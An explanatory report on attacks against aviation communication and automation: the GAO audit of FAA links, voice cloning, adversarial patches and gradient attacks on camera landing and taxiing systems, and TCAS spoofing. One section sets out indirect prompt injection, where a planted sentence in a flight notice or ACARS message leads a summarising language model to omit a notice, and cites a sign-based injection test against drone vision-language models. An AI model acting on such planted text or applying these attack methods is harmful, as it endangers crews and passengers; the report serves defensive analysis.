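The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its review of these links on 21 September 2026. Congress had asked how vulnerable US airspace was to attacks through the radio spectrum. GAO selected eight FAA systems that depend on radio and compared their security records with NIST guidance. It also read the FAA's own vulnerability assessments, compared the FAA's cooperation with others against eight recommended practices, and interviewed officials and industry representatives. This method can reveal weaknesses in design and management, but not how often a forged message would fool a crew.

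GAO traced the text applications' weaknesses to authentication, encryption and protocol design. As with ADS-B, a receiver cannot verify who sent a message. Without encryption, outsiders can read the traffic, which also helps them imitate it. Protocol design covers the rules of the exchange, such as which messages a system accepts and in what order. According to *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links*, engineers developed both systems before modern safeguards became common.

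The audit gives two examples of spoofed messages. In the first, an attacker cancels a flight's clearance, the controller's permission to fly a given route. A crew that believes the message would have to stop and sort out the confusion, and many such messages at a busy airport could cause long delays. The second could result in an unsafe flight. The cancellation is easier to catch because the crew will normally contact the controller for a new clearance, while the crew has no such reason to call about a false instruction that looks routine.

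Seven of the eight systems had no formal risk assessment of their own. The FAA relied instead on one general assessment of spectrum risks, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Knows Someone Could Fake Its Air Traffic Instructions* (2026). GAO objected because a general assessment treats every system as about equally exposed, whatever its design and protections. The same account lists further gaps:

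- Four systems' documents cited a NIST standard that had been out of date since 2021.
- Five systems lacked required protections for high-impact systems, including contingency planning and protection against flooding with traffic.
- One system's documents disagreed about whether it was high-impact or moderate.
- One system had missed its annual security assessment since 2023.

According to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, FAA officials also said they have no round-the-clock monitoring and lack specialised tools to detect interference or spoofing as it happens, although such tools exist. They cited budget constraints. The agency therefore investigates after someone reports a problem. This is a serious limit for forged messages, because a crew that believes a message is real won't report it.

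GAO found that the FAA fully met two of the eight cooperation practices and partly met the other six. The FAA had defined roles within formal interagency groups but had no procedures for sharing information with non-federal partners outside them. An airline might be the first to notice a strange text message, so the lack of a reporting procedure could delay a warning to everyone else.

GAO made nine recommendations, and the Department of Transportation accepted all of them on the FAA's behalf. They cover managing spectrum risks, cooperating with other organisations, and securing the message applications. One is to continuously monitor interference, spoofing and jamming, and another is to strengthen authentication and data protection in ACARS and CPDLC, as AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* reports. GAO also wants the FAA to begin by comprehensively assessing the threats and what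 it needs to address them.

Some reactions to the audit went beyond its evidence. Senator Ron Wyden called the communications "incredibly insecure" (Shepardson, 2026, *US aircraft communications with FAA ‘incredibly insecure,’ senator says*), which is a fair description of links without authentication. The text of a forged clearance may look perfect, but the crew can call the controller to check it, so Bureaucracy Times overstates the problem when it claims that a pilot has no reliable way to recognise one. PJ Media's *FAA Knows Aircraft Comms Can Be Spoofed* (2026) notes that GAO did not find that a spoofed message had caused an accident. The past incidents in GAO's public summary all involve GPS interference, including one around Dallas in 2022 that delayed more than 230 departures.

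### How speech recognition turns radio calls into data

Speech recognition software on a radio frequency sends a controller's tool its best guess at the words, whereas a human listener can ask the speaker to repeat something that sounded odd. A typical system first measures how the sound's energy varies by pitch over successive fractions of a second. A neural network and a decoder then find the most likely words. Finally, another program extracts the call sign, the type of instruction and any value, such as an altitude.

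In the classic version of the second stage, the decoder looks for the word sequence *W* that best explains the sound *X*:

*W\* = argmax P(X | W) · P(W)*

The first factor is the probability of that sound if someone had spoken those words. The second is the probability of the words before the system hears anything. Air traffic phraseology is repetitive, which makes the second factor much easier to estimate. Noise, clipped transmissions and unfamiliar accents make estimates of the first less reliable. Controllers' speech usually reaches the software from a good microphone on a wired connection, while pilots' speech arrives over the radio with cockpit noise and is usually recognized less accurately.

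Small error rates per word add up. If the software gets each word right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all of a five-word call sign right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and all of a ten-word instruction right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Developers reduce these errors by giving the software a list of the flights in the area. In *A Two-Step Approach to Leverage Contextual Data* (2022), Nigmatulina, Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues raised the probability of call signs that appeared in surveillance data, then matched the recognised call sign against the same data. Together the two steps improved call-sign recognition by as much as 53.7 percentage points. But a list can also turn a garbled call sign into another flight's, particularly when two flights on the frequency have similar numbers. It also makes the software depend on surveillance data, so if a ghost track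 enters the list, the software becomes more likely to output that aircraft's call sign. This last risk is an inference from the design, as nobody appears to have tested it.

Noise is accidental, but an attacker can choose sound to cause a particular mistake. Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) showed that small, calculated changes to an ordinary recording could make a speech recogniser produce any sentence the attacker wanted. To a person, the altered recording sounded almost the same as the original. The attack succeeded every time against Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech recogniser. This white-box evasion attack fed the audio directly to the software as a file. The altered recordings stopped working when played through the air, but other researchers later made examples that still worked when played in a room.

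Aviation radio also makes such an attack harder because it carries only a narrow range of pitches, which may remove part of a carefully calculated change. To alter a genuine call, the attacker would also have to transmit over it, and two simultaneous transmissions on an aviation frequency often produce a squeal that people notice. No published experiment appears to have shown such an attack passing through an aviation radio link and changing an entry in a controller's tool.

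A much simpler attack is to speak clearly and pretend to be someone else. The software may then transcribe every word correctly and still give the controller false information.

### Cloned voices

Voice cloning software uses recordings of a person to produce new speech in their voice. Recordings of air traffic controllers are easy to find because hobbyists record air traffic frequencies and put them online. Ghazanfari and colleagues list cloned voices among the threats to radio communication, along with replayed recordings of controllers and transmissions that mask a genuine call. Their survey concerns a future generation of electric air taxis, and its inclusion of cloned voices is not evidence that anyone has used them in an attack.

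There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a cloned voice on an air traffic frequency, but impersonation by ordinary human voice has happened. In 2016 a former airline baggage handler made false calls on frequencies around Melbourne, and a Virgin Australia crew abandoned a landing because of one of them. He was later convicted. That he did this without AI is a reason to be cautious about how much difference cloning would make.

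Voice cloning works well in telephone fraud because the victim recognises the voice of a relative or manager. But airline crews rarely know the controllers they speak to. They talk to many in one flight, and controllers change shifts, so an unfamiliar voice raises little suspicion if the speaker uses the right phraseology. Cloning would help most when the attacker copies a controller the crew has just been talking to, since a sudden change of voice might otherwise give the attacker away. It could also help an attacker who lacks fluent English or a suitable accent. The narrow audio band of aviation radio may hide flaws in the cloned voice that a listener would hear over a better connection.

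The risk to speech recognition tools depends on where they get their audio. If a tool updates a flight's cleared altitude whenever it detects a controller giving one, and it takes the controller's speech from the radio, a forged call can change the entry. Someone with only a radio cannot do this if the tool takes the speech from the wire behind the controller's own microphone. Pilots' speech reaches the controller by radio, so a false pilot could read back an instruction that the real crew never heard, and a readback checker would mark the exchange as correct because the words match.

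Software that identifies speakers by their voices would not solve this problem, because a clone is built to sound like the genuine speaker, and a legitimate relief controller may not match any voice in the system's records.

### Prompt injection in notices and messages

Written messages create a different problem for large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Before a flight, crews read notices about closed runways, failed beacons and restricted airspace. The notices for a long flight can fill dozens of pages, most of them irrelevant, so a program that summarizes them is attractive. Airlines could also use such a program to sort crew reports or maintenance messages.

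A language model receives its operator's instructions and the text to be summarised as one sequence of words. Developers can mark where the instructions end and train the model to respect the mark, but the model processes both parts in the same way. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing a sentence in the text that reads like an instruction, which the model may follow. A sentence in one notice might, for instance, cause the model to leave a different notice out of the summary.

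In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the indirect form of the attack, in which the attacker never talks to the model. They put instructions in material that an assistant would later retrieve, such as a web page, and steered its answers to an unsuspecting user. Developers have since trained models to resist such text, which makes attacks less reliable, but they can still succeed.

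No published test of prompt injection on an aviation notice summariser seems to exist, so the risk is inferred from web and office assistants. Access would be harder in aviation in one respect, because the public cannot post official notices. An attacker would need an authorised account or would have to get text past the issuing office. ACARS offers less protection, because someone who can forge an ACARS message can choose its free text. SMART reportedly uses no generative AI, so it would not be exposed to this attack.

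The damage depends on whether someone checks the model's output and what the model is allowed to do. A dispatcher who reads the summary alongside the original notices can catch a missing runway closure, but a crew that sees only the summary may not learn of the closure until the controller mentions it. A model with permission to send messages or change a flight plan could pass the attacker's instruction on to other systems.

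Official notices have identifying numbers, so an ordinary program can catch some omissions by checking that the output accounts for every notice in the input. It cannot check whether the model summarised each notice accurately. For the most dangerous items, it is safer not to use the model. The international notice format includes a short code for the subject and its status, and a hand-written rule can use that code to put every closed runway at the top of the page.

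### Readback, signatures and conflicting instructions

Readback is the oldest defence and was designed to catch mishearing. If a crew reads back 8,000 feet after the controller said 6,000, the controller can correct it. Against a forger, readback helps only if the real controller hears it and realises that no controller gave that instruction. This can work well on a shared voice frequency, but it fails if the controller is busy, if the forger transmits over the readback, or if the aircraft is too low or too far away for the controller's receiver. With CPDLC, other crews do not see the exchange, so they cannot notice the forgery. A ground system can still flag a reply to a message it never sent, if the reply reaches it.

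Digital signatures deal with forgery more directly. The sender uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. The signed content must include a timestamp or sequence number, or an attacker could record a genuine clearance and resend it later. The length of the signature is much less of a problem here than it is for ADS-B. A 512-bit signature takes about 0.2 seconds to send on an old ACARS link at 2,400 bits per second and about 0.016 seconds on the newer VHF link at 31,500 bits per second, not counting overhead.

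Getting signatures adopted is difficult, as it is for ADS-B, although standards for a successor data network based on internet protocols include authentication. A signature shows only that the sender had the key, so an intruder inside an air traffic centre's message system could send false instructions with valid signatures. Conventional voice radio has no provision for signatures.

Transmitter fingerprinting could help detect forged voice transmissions without new equipment on aircraft. Small differences between components make each radio's signal distinctive, for example in its exact frequency or in how it rises when someone presses the transmit button. A monitoring station can learn these traits and flag an unfamiliar transmitter. But the traits change with temperature and age, and airlines replace radios during maintenance. A forger might also transmit from a place where an aircraft can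 receive the signal but the monitoring station can't.

Even an accurate fingerprinting system would produce mostly false alarms, because forged calls are rare. Suppose one call in ten million is forged and the system wrongly flags one genuine call in a thousand. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each forged call, and controllers would soon learn to ignore it. Fingerprinting is more useful as a second check when a crew or controller already has reason to doubt a call, or for tracing a transmitter afterwards.

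Crews and automated aircraft also need to know what to do when voice and data disagree. The defences that Ghazanfari and colleagues describe include a fixed rule for such conflicts and holding, which means that the aircraft keeps to its last confirmed clearance until someone resolves the conflict. If the rule always preferred voice or always preferred data, an attacker would know which one to fake. The confirmation should come over a channel that the attacker probably does not control, such as another frequency or a satellite telephone.

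Holding can also be dangerous, because the disputed instruction may be a genuine one to avoid other traffic, and an aircraft at 800 km/h covers almost 7 km in 30 seconds. An attacker who knows the rule could send contradictory messages just to make aircraft hold. The rule therefore needs a time limit and an exception for urgent instructions, but the exception is hard to write because a forger can claim urgency too.

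## Attacks on camera-based landing and taxiing

A camera receives no radio signals, so satellite spoofing and forged messages do not affect it directly. But an attacker may be able to change the scene in front of it with a printed pattern, a beam of light or paint. Researchers have tried this on stored images, in simulators, and on people, road vehicles and small drones. There appears to be no public case of such an attack on an aircraft in airline service, where very few vision systems guide landings or taxiing so far.

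### From pixels to a position

Airliners can already land themselves at well-equipped airports. According to *LARD* (2023), which introduced a widely used set of runway images, that equipment is expensive to install and maintain, and using it allows fewer landings per hour, so it is reserved for bad weather. A camera could provide guidance on more approaches.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use a neural network to mark the four corners of the runway in the image. The real corners have known coordinates, so a second program can search for the aircraft position *p* and orientation *R* from which they would appear where the network marked them:

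*minimise over p and R: Σᵢ |yᵢ − project(ξᵢ; p, R)|²*

*ξᵢ* is the true location of corner *i*, *yᵢ* is its marked location in the image, and *project* calculates where a camera at *p* would see the corner. The best versions of the network were off by 0.5 to 0.8 pixels on average.

Small pixel errors matter because the runway is far away. Suppose each pixel spans one metre at a distance of 3 km, so a runway 45 metres wide covers 45 pixels. If the network measures the runway as 46 pixels wide, the estimated distance will be about 65 metres too short.

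Taxiing requires less geometric information than landing. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that many researchers have used as a test case, uses a forward-facing camera on the right wing. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), its neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller converts these estimates into a steering command. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

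Each steering correction changes the next camera image, so a good image can correct the error caused by a bad one. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) tested a similar controller in a simulator, giving it one image per second while the aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second. At that speed, a heading error of five degrees carries the aircraft 1.5 metres sideways in about three and a half seconds. An attacker would therefore have to spoil three or four images in a row to push the aircraft that far off course.

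### The mathematics of evasion

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to increase it. If *x* is the image, *y* the right answer and *f* the network, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves

*maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε*

The limit *ε* keeps the change small. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as a runway 20 metres to the left, instead minimises the loss against that answer.

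A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient *∇ₓL*, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel becomes brighter. The fast gradient sign method uses it once, moving every pixel by the full allowance in the direction that increases the loss:

*x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))*

This step assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole distance, which is only roughly true of a neural network. Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps of size *α* and recalculates the gradient after each one:

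*xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))]*

If a pixel has changed by more than the limit, the projection *Π* brings it back to the limit. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses the repeated form as its main attack because it is stronger than the single step. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) showed that both methods also work on networks that output a quantity, such as a distance or a steering angle.

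In a linear model, small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a detector multiplies 1,000 inputs by weights of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports a runway if the total is above a threshold. For one image, the total is 2.0 above the threshold. The attacker changes every input by 0.25, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. Each change lowers the total by 0.0025, so together they lower it by 2.5, and the detector no longer reports a runway.

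Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about √1,000 × 0.0025, or 0.08, a small fraction of the margin. Larger images make the attack easier. With 100,000 inputs and weights of the same size, changing each input by just over 0.002 would be enough.

### Runway detectors

In *LipSSD*, the clearest recent test on runway images, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) trained a standard object detector on the newer version of LARD, whose images come from several flight simulators. They then used digital, white-box attacks against it on 1,000 randomly chosen test images. They measured performance by mean average precision, which combines how many runways the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A detection counts as right if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

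The detector scored 95.1% on clean images. An attack meant to hide runways lowered the score to 16.0%, and one that created false detections lowered it to 4.3%. Attacks on the classification and location parts of the training loss lowered it to 2.6% and 1.6%, respectively.

The researchers made only tiny changes to each image. They limited the square root of the summed squared changes in brightness to 1.0, where each brightness value runs from 0 to 1. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in three colours has about 3.1 million such values. A change spread evenly across them could alter each by only about 0.0006, or a seventh of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The attack could instead change, for example, 100 values by 0.1 each. Nobody could paint either change on an airfield. The result is strong evidence that the detector is fragile, but it does little to show that someone standing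 beside a runway could exploit this.

It also does not show how the attack would affect the flight path, since the researchers did not connect the detector to a simulated aircraft. If the detector missed the runway, the crew or the automation would probably abandon the approach, which takes extra time and fuel. Reporting the runway slightly to one side could be more dangerous, yet the predicted box might still overlap the true one enough to count as a correct detection.

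Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, connected the camera, estimator and controller in a flight simulator and used a program to search for landings that violated their specification. If the program also varied an attacker's patch, the same kind of search would show whether an attack on pixels leads to a bad touchdown.

### Taxiway markings and road experiments

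The evidence on how vision errors affect a taxiing aircraft's path comes from simulations of accidental failures, not attacks. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), the TaxiNet neural network misidentified ordinary runway markings as the centreline and steered the simulated aircraft off the runway. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), found that a similar scene caused no failure at night on some runways, because the lit centreline lights helped the network locate the aircraft.

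If legitimate airport markings can cause this, an attacker might do it with paint and no knowledge of gradients. *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022) deliberately altered simulated taxiing images, rather than the pavement, and fed the resulting position estimates to a controller, which then scored worse on a measure of steering.

Most tests of altered surfaces involve cars. In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and Gill (2019) painted black lines on a simulated road, which made driving networks steer wrongly. The lines produced activity inside the networks like that for entirely different scenes from the training data. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a patch resembling dirt misled a lane-centring system from all 18 simulated starting positions, on both a highway and a local road,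 and the simulated car hit a barrier or a truck as intended. The patch was 70 metres long, and an airport would probably notice something that size on a taxiway.

### Hiding aircraft from a detector

Printed patches can also hide aircraft. Ghazanfari and colleagues scaled the patch to the size of the aircraft in the image and reduced the average precision of common detectors by up to 48%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reported larger reductions in detection from the air, up to 87.86% in white-box attacks and 85.48% in black-box attacks. The patch could hide an object even when placed beside it.

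Both results concern images taken from above, so they apply more to a drone inspecting an apron than to a cockpit camera looking for traffic. A distant aircraft may cover only a few pixels in a cockpit camera's image, and a patch on its fuselage would cover even fewer. *AVOIDDS* (2023) provides images and a simulator for testing how well a camera detects other aircraft for collision avoidance, but it did not include attacks.

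Some experimental drones use vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. An attacker can try to control these models with a readable sign, a visual form of the prompt injection that threatens notice summarisers. *CHAI* (2025) tested this on a drone landing task. With simulated rain over the images, the attack succeeded in 72% of cases against GPT-4o and 62.5% against InternVL. A network that only marks runway corners does not have this weakness, because it does not follow written commands.

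### Why physical attacks are harder

In a digital attack, the attacker sets every pixel, whereas sunlight, haze, the lens and the camera's processing change a printed patch before it reaches the network. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) lists distance, large changes of scale, viewpoint, light and weather as the reasons patches are harder to use from the air than at ground level. It also cites work showing that a patch's effect can vary strongly between cameras.

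Attackers prepare for this variation by designing the patch for many conditions at once. They simulate the patch at different sizes, angles and brightness levels, and look for the one that causes the highest average loss:

*maximise over the patch q: average over t of L(f(x with t(q) inserted), y)*

Each *t* is one combination of conditions. As the range of conditions widens, a single pattern can be tailored less closely to any one of them. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) describes this approach and credits Brown and colleagues with the first printable patch for image classifiers.

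A landing aircraft covers an unusually wide range of distances. The following figures are based on the camera from the earlier example, a three-degree descent at 70 metres per second, and a flat sheet 10 metres square near the touchdown point.

| Distance to the sheet | Width in the image | Height in the image | Time until the aircraft reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 10 pixels | 0.5 pixels | 43 seconds |
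| 1,000 m | 30 pixels | 1.6 pixels | 14 seconds |
| 300 m | 100 pixels | 5 pixels | 4 seconds |

The sheet looks so flat because the camera sees it at a grazing angle, which shortens it by a factor of about 19. Until the last few seconds, it covers too few pixels to show a detailed pattern. Large, simple shapes such as stripes would be easier to make out, which is another reason to take altered markings seriously.

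Few published physical tests use distances close to these. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches that hid them from a detector most effectively at 1 to 1.5 metres and from straight ahead. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises the field for running unsystematic physical tests and showing isolated successes that hide how often patches fail.

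Because the aircraft is moving, a patch must work across many frames. Suppose the software discards a runway only after ten missed frames in a row, and a patch hides the runway in 20% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing all ten frames in a given run would be about one in ten million. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so a patch that works in one will often work in the next. The true chance is between one in ten million and 20%, and only a test on video can narrow it down.

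Some researchers keep the patch effective by moving it with the victim. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), an attacker's car drives ahead of a self-driving car and changes a displayed pattern to lead the victim along a chosen route. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) presents a method for planning the patterns and positions of several flying patches to steer a camera-guided drone. A patch on the ground beside a runway cannot follow an aircraft in this way.

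An attacker who uses light doesn't need to print anything, but light weakens with distance. According to *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), one attack that blinded a car's camera worked only from 50 to 200 centimetres away. Bursts of light can also disrupt a camera's automatic exposure, which takes one to six seconds to settle. Lasers reach much farther, and people already point them at aircraft thousands of times a year, endangering pilots' sight. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) treats a laser's effect on a camera as damage to a random area of the image. Such damage can hide something, but it is a poor way to produce a false position chosen by the attacker.

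Projecting light on the ground gives an attacker more control. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes how researchers steered a drone by moving a grid projected beneath it. The drone's software treated the grid's movement as drift and corrected for it. This attack is far better suited to a small drone hovering low over a dim surface than to an airliner approaching a runway in daylight.

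### Removing patches and training on attacked images

Some defences try to find a patch and erase it before the main network processes the image. Others limit how much any small area can influence the result. Ghazanfari and colleagues cite PatchCleanser, which covers different parts of the image in turn and compares the answers. If one cover hides the whole patch, the network can still get the right answer from the rest of the image. The method's proof applies only to patches up to an assumed size, and the method was designed for classifying images. A landing system needs the exact positions of the runway's corners, and covering a patch near the threshold may also cover a corner.

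An attacker who knows about a patch remover can design a patch to get past it, by adding a second term to the quantity being maximised:

*L_detector + λ · L_remover*

The second term rewards patches that the remover misses, and *λ* sets its importance. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of cars seen from above, tests defences against patches designed to evade them, since this is the hardest case for the defender. Tests with patches designed without regard to the defence give little evidence of how well it would stop a determined attacker. On runways, a remover might also erase the stripes and large numbers, because they are bold local patterns, but nobody seems to have tested this.

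Adversarial training puts attacked images into the training set. The developer looks for parameters *θ* that keep the loss low even after the attacker has done the worst possible within the limit:

*minimise over θ: average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]*

*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this to LARD. The network estimated six quantities, including distance along the approach and the aircraft's pitch and roll. Seven kinds of digital attack raised its average error from 19.5% to 21.4% on simulated images and from 26.3% to 29.0% on images from real landings. The increase is small, but there were only 103 real images, and the researchers used the same attack algorithms in training and testing. The experiment therefore does not show how well the network would perform under attacks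 that were not used in training.

Lébé and colleagues tested that on everyday photographs. Adversarial training reduced their standard detector's score on clean images from 78.7% to 64.1%. Under an unfamiliar attack that changed the labels of objects, it kept 38.4%, compared with 0.5% without the training. Their own method limits the network's sensitivity directly. A function *g* with Lipschitz constant *K* satisfies

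*‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖*

so a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. The researchers built most of their detector from layers that obey such a limit. Combining a variant of it with adversarial training raised the score under the label attack to 53.7%.

Without an attack, the limited detector scored 94.8% on the runway images, almost as well as the standard one. Under the four attacks, it scored between 20.3% and 47.7%. The attacks used the defended detector's own gradients, so its advantage did not come from hiding information from the attacker. But even its best result under attack was about half its normal score, and the measured improvement is not a certified guarantee. Neither defence would necessarily help if the developers had started from a backdoored vision model.

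### Checking the answer against geometry and other sensors

Another approach allows for network errors by checking whether the output is geometrically consistent. The four runway corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. Valentin and colleagues adapted a method that satellite receivers use to find a faulty signal. They compute the best-fitting aircraft position, project the runway back into the image, and reject the result if the corners do not match. When they shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, no possible aircraft position fit all four corners, and the check clearly separated the false cases from the normal ones.

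The method was not tested against an attacker, and it is known to miss some errors. If the errors in all four corners are perfectly correlated, the false corners can fit a false position exactly. An attacker could in principle choose a false position and then calculate where the corners should appear. This adds only a few constraints to a digital attack. It would be much harder with a physical patch, since one pattern would have to move all four corners by the right amounts while the aircraft approaches.

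Comparing camera output with other sensors forces the attacker to deceive two kinds of equipment. A study of boats, *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), gives an idea of the benefit. A pattern that could be printed on a hull made two camera detectors known to the attacker miss 18% and 23% of the boats they would otherwise have found. The figure fell to between 5% and 8% against a different type of detector that the attacker had not used. The samples are small. The 18% is 6 boats out of 33, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 34%. A missed boat still left a radar track with no matching camera detection. The study assumed that this mismatch would raise an alarm but did not test it.

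A radio altimeter can check a landing aircraft's height but not its sideways position. GNSS can check both, unless someone is spoofing it in the same area. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses, and the ground shape it records can be compared with the camera's picture. But LiDAR can also be fooled. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* reports that an object on a car's roof made the whole car disappear from LiDAR detection 80% of the time. Ghazanfari and colleagues also cite attacks that deceive camera and LiDAR together.

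The system also needs a safe response when a check fails. In the 2023 TaxiNet study, the aircraft slowed whenever a monitor flagged an image, and stopped if the alarms continued. In one test case, this reduced the share of situations that led to failure from 25.75% to 18.24%. An attacker could still block a taxiway by triggering alarms until an aircraft stops. In the air, the equivalent response is to abandon the approach, and an attacker who can trigger it repeatedly can close a runway to aircraft that depend on cameras.

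### Crews, instrument guidance and brief exposure

Pilots have good reasons to doubt that these attacks would work against an airliner. Except in the bad-weather landings that existing automatic equipment handles, a pilot has to see the runway by a set point in the approach. A camera needs much the same visibility, so the crew can usually see the runway whenever the camera is useful. If a patch made the runway vanish from the system's output, the pilot would see that the system was wrong. Most large airports also have an instrument landing system, whose radio beams show whether the aircraft is left, right, above or below the correct path. Any large error in the camera system's estimate would conflict with the position shown by the beams.

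An attacker can forge those beams. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) describes how a rogue transmitter could move the apparent touchdown zone to the far end of the runway. The false signal might look like normal variation while the aircraft is still far from the runway. The possibility of forgery supports the sceptics as much as it answers them, because an attacker who can forge the beams has little need for a patch, and one who uses both has to make the two false positions agree.

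The objection is weaker where those protections are missing. Shoouri and colleagues designed their system for smaller airports without an instrument approach, where a camera would be most useful but there would be the fewest other sources to check it against. Uncrewed aircraft have no pilot on board to check the view outside. Brief exposure to an attack can still be dangerous close to the ground, because an error in the last four seconds leaves a pilot little time to recognise it and take over.

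Taxiing is a more plausible target than landing because the aircraft moves slowly, the markings are close to the camera, and altered paint stays in place for every passing aircraft until an inspector notices it. The attacker would need access to the airfield. The attack would probably send an aircraft onto the grass or block a taxiway, but at a busy airport it could also cause a collision.

In published work, no one seems to have placed a pattern at a real airport, filmed it from an approaching or taxiing aircraft, and run the video through a complete guidance system. Rules do not yet require such a test. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that the frameworks for air taxi landing sites cover lighting and geometry but have no criteria for deliberate attacks on vision, and that no standard benchmark combines attacks with weather and motion.

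## False inputs to collision avoidance and automated separation

A collision avoidance system uses only a few numbers about each nearby aircraft, mainly its distance, its altitude and how fast both are changing. An attacker has far less to alter than in a camera image, but crews follow the system's instructions within seconds, even if those contradict an air traffic controller's. An attacker could make the system react to an aircraft that does not exist, or stop it from reacting to one that does. Researchers have done both to a real TCAS unit in a laboratory.

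### How TCAS decides when to act

TCAS itself measures the distance to another aircraft. It sends a radio query to the aircraft's transponder, which replies after a fixed delay, and TCAS calculates the distance from the time the exchange took. The reply contains the aircraft's altitude. TCAS also uses an antenna to estimate direction, but the estimate is too inaccurate for planning a turn, so TCAS gives only vertical instructions.

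To estimate the time to closest approach, TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed:

*τ = range / closing speed*

Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots are 30 seconds from meeting. Between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a resolution advisory at 30 seconds. A traffic advisory, which only warns the crew to look for the other aircraft, comes at 45 seconds, or 7.5 nautical miles in this example. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) gives thresholds for resolution advisories that rise from 15 seconds just above 1,000 feet to 35 seconds above 20,000 feet. Below 1,000 feet, TCAS issues only traffic advisories.

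Simple division fails when two aircraft drift together slowly. At 0.6 nautical miles and a closing speed of 20 knots, *τ* is 108 seconds, although a small turn by either aircraft could cause a collision much sooner. TCAS therefore uses a corrected formula with a minimum distance *D*:

*τ = (R − D²/R) / closing speed*

Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, *D* is 0.55 nautical miles for a resolution advisory. The corrected time is then 17 seconds, below the 25-second threshold at that altitude. For the two fast aircraft, the correction shortens the original 30 seconds by less than a second.

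To issue a resolution advisory, TCAS must also predict that the aircraft will pass within a set vertical distance of each other, between 300 and 700 feet depending on altitude. None of these tests uses direction, so it does not matter that a transmitter at a fixed place on the ground cannot change the direction its signals come from.

### How ACAS X chooses the cheapest action

ACAS X gets its measurements in much the same way but looks up its advice in an optimised table, not a neural network. The model behind the table is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. For every state *s* and action *a*, the table holds the expected total cost:

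*Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)*

*C* is the immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that the encounter moves to state *s′*. The minimum means that the system will also choose the lowest-cost action at the next step. The calculation runs backward because each cost depends on later ones.

Suppose ACAS X assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 20 to an advisory. If the chance of a collision is 0.5% without an advisory and 0.05% after a climb, the expected penalty is 50 without the advisory and 25 with it, so ACAS X tells the crew to climb. If the chances are 0.1% and 0.01%, the expected penalties are 10 and 21, so it issues no advisory. The real table covers many more actions and a longer time horizon.

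The system never knows the exact state, because its measurements contain errors. It keeps a probability *b(s)* for each possible state and picks the action with the lowest average cost, Σ *b(s) · Q(s, a)*. After each new measurement *o*, it updates the probabilities:

*b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)*

The term *P(o | s′)* models sensor error. It gives the probability of measurement *o* if the other aircraft is in state *s′* and its equipment works normally. Normal sensor errors are usually small and unrelated to how much trouble they would cause. An attacker chooses false measurements to cause the most trouble, and can keep them consistent from one second to the next.

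False readings that agree with each other also increase the system's confidence in its estimate. If nine independent distance readings each have a typical error of 30 metres, their average has an error of about 10 metres. Averaging forged readings narrows the estimate in the same way, even though no aircraft is there. In every state the system considers, the aircraft exists, so no amount of evidence can raise the probability that it does not.

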